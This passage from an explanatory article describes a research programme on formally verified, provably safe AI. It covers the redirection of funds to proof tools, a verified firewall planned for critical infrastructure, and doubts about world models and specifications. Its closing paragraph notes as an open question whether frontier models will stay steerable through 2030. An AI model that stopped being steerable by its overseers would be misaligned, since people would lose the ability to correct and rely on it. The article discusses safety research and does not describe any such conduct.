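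It also dropped a plan to develop its own specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million set aside for them into tools for formal modelling and proof. Frontier models had improved faster than expected, so Dalrymple thought ordinary ones would soon be able to do most of what the specialised systems were meant to do. He had already expected to reject every team that applied for the money.

The tools are meant to let many AI agents write software, models and proofs in parallel while people focus on checking the specifications. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. In an earlier American defence programme, software with formally verified parts survived sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carried people. The work needed for such proofs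 has historically grown very quickly with the size of the software, and Ammann is betting that AI will change this.

### What sceptics doubt

One objection is that a proof about traffic holds only if the world model, the mathematical description of traffic, is right. If the model lets other drivers do anything, an accident is always possible and no car can be proved safe. If it assumes that they behave sensibly, the proof doesn't cover drivers who don't. The move to cybersecurity reduces this problem because the meaning of a computer program can be defined exactly, but it also takes the programme further from the original question of what a powerful AI system might do in the world.

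Specifications are the other weak point, as they were in 2019. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme therefore funds research on how to help people write and inspect specifications, and how to decide whose idea of acceptable risk they should reflect. It is uncertain whether this research will succeed.

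Shah and colleagues gave less weight to general theoretical guarantees because powerful AI might arrive before the guarantees do. Supporters of guarantees can answer that AI will speed up the proofs. Ammann's plan assumes this, but lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay steerable enough through 2030 for people to rely on their help.
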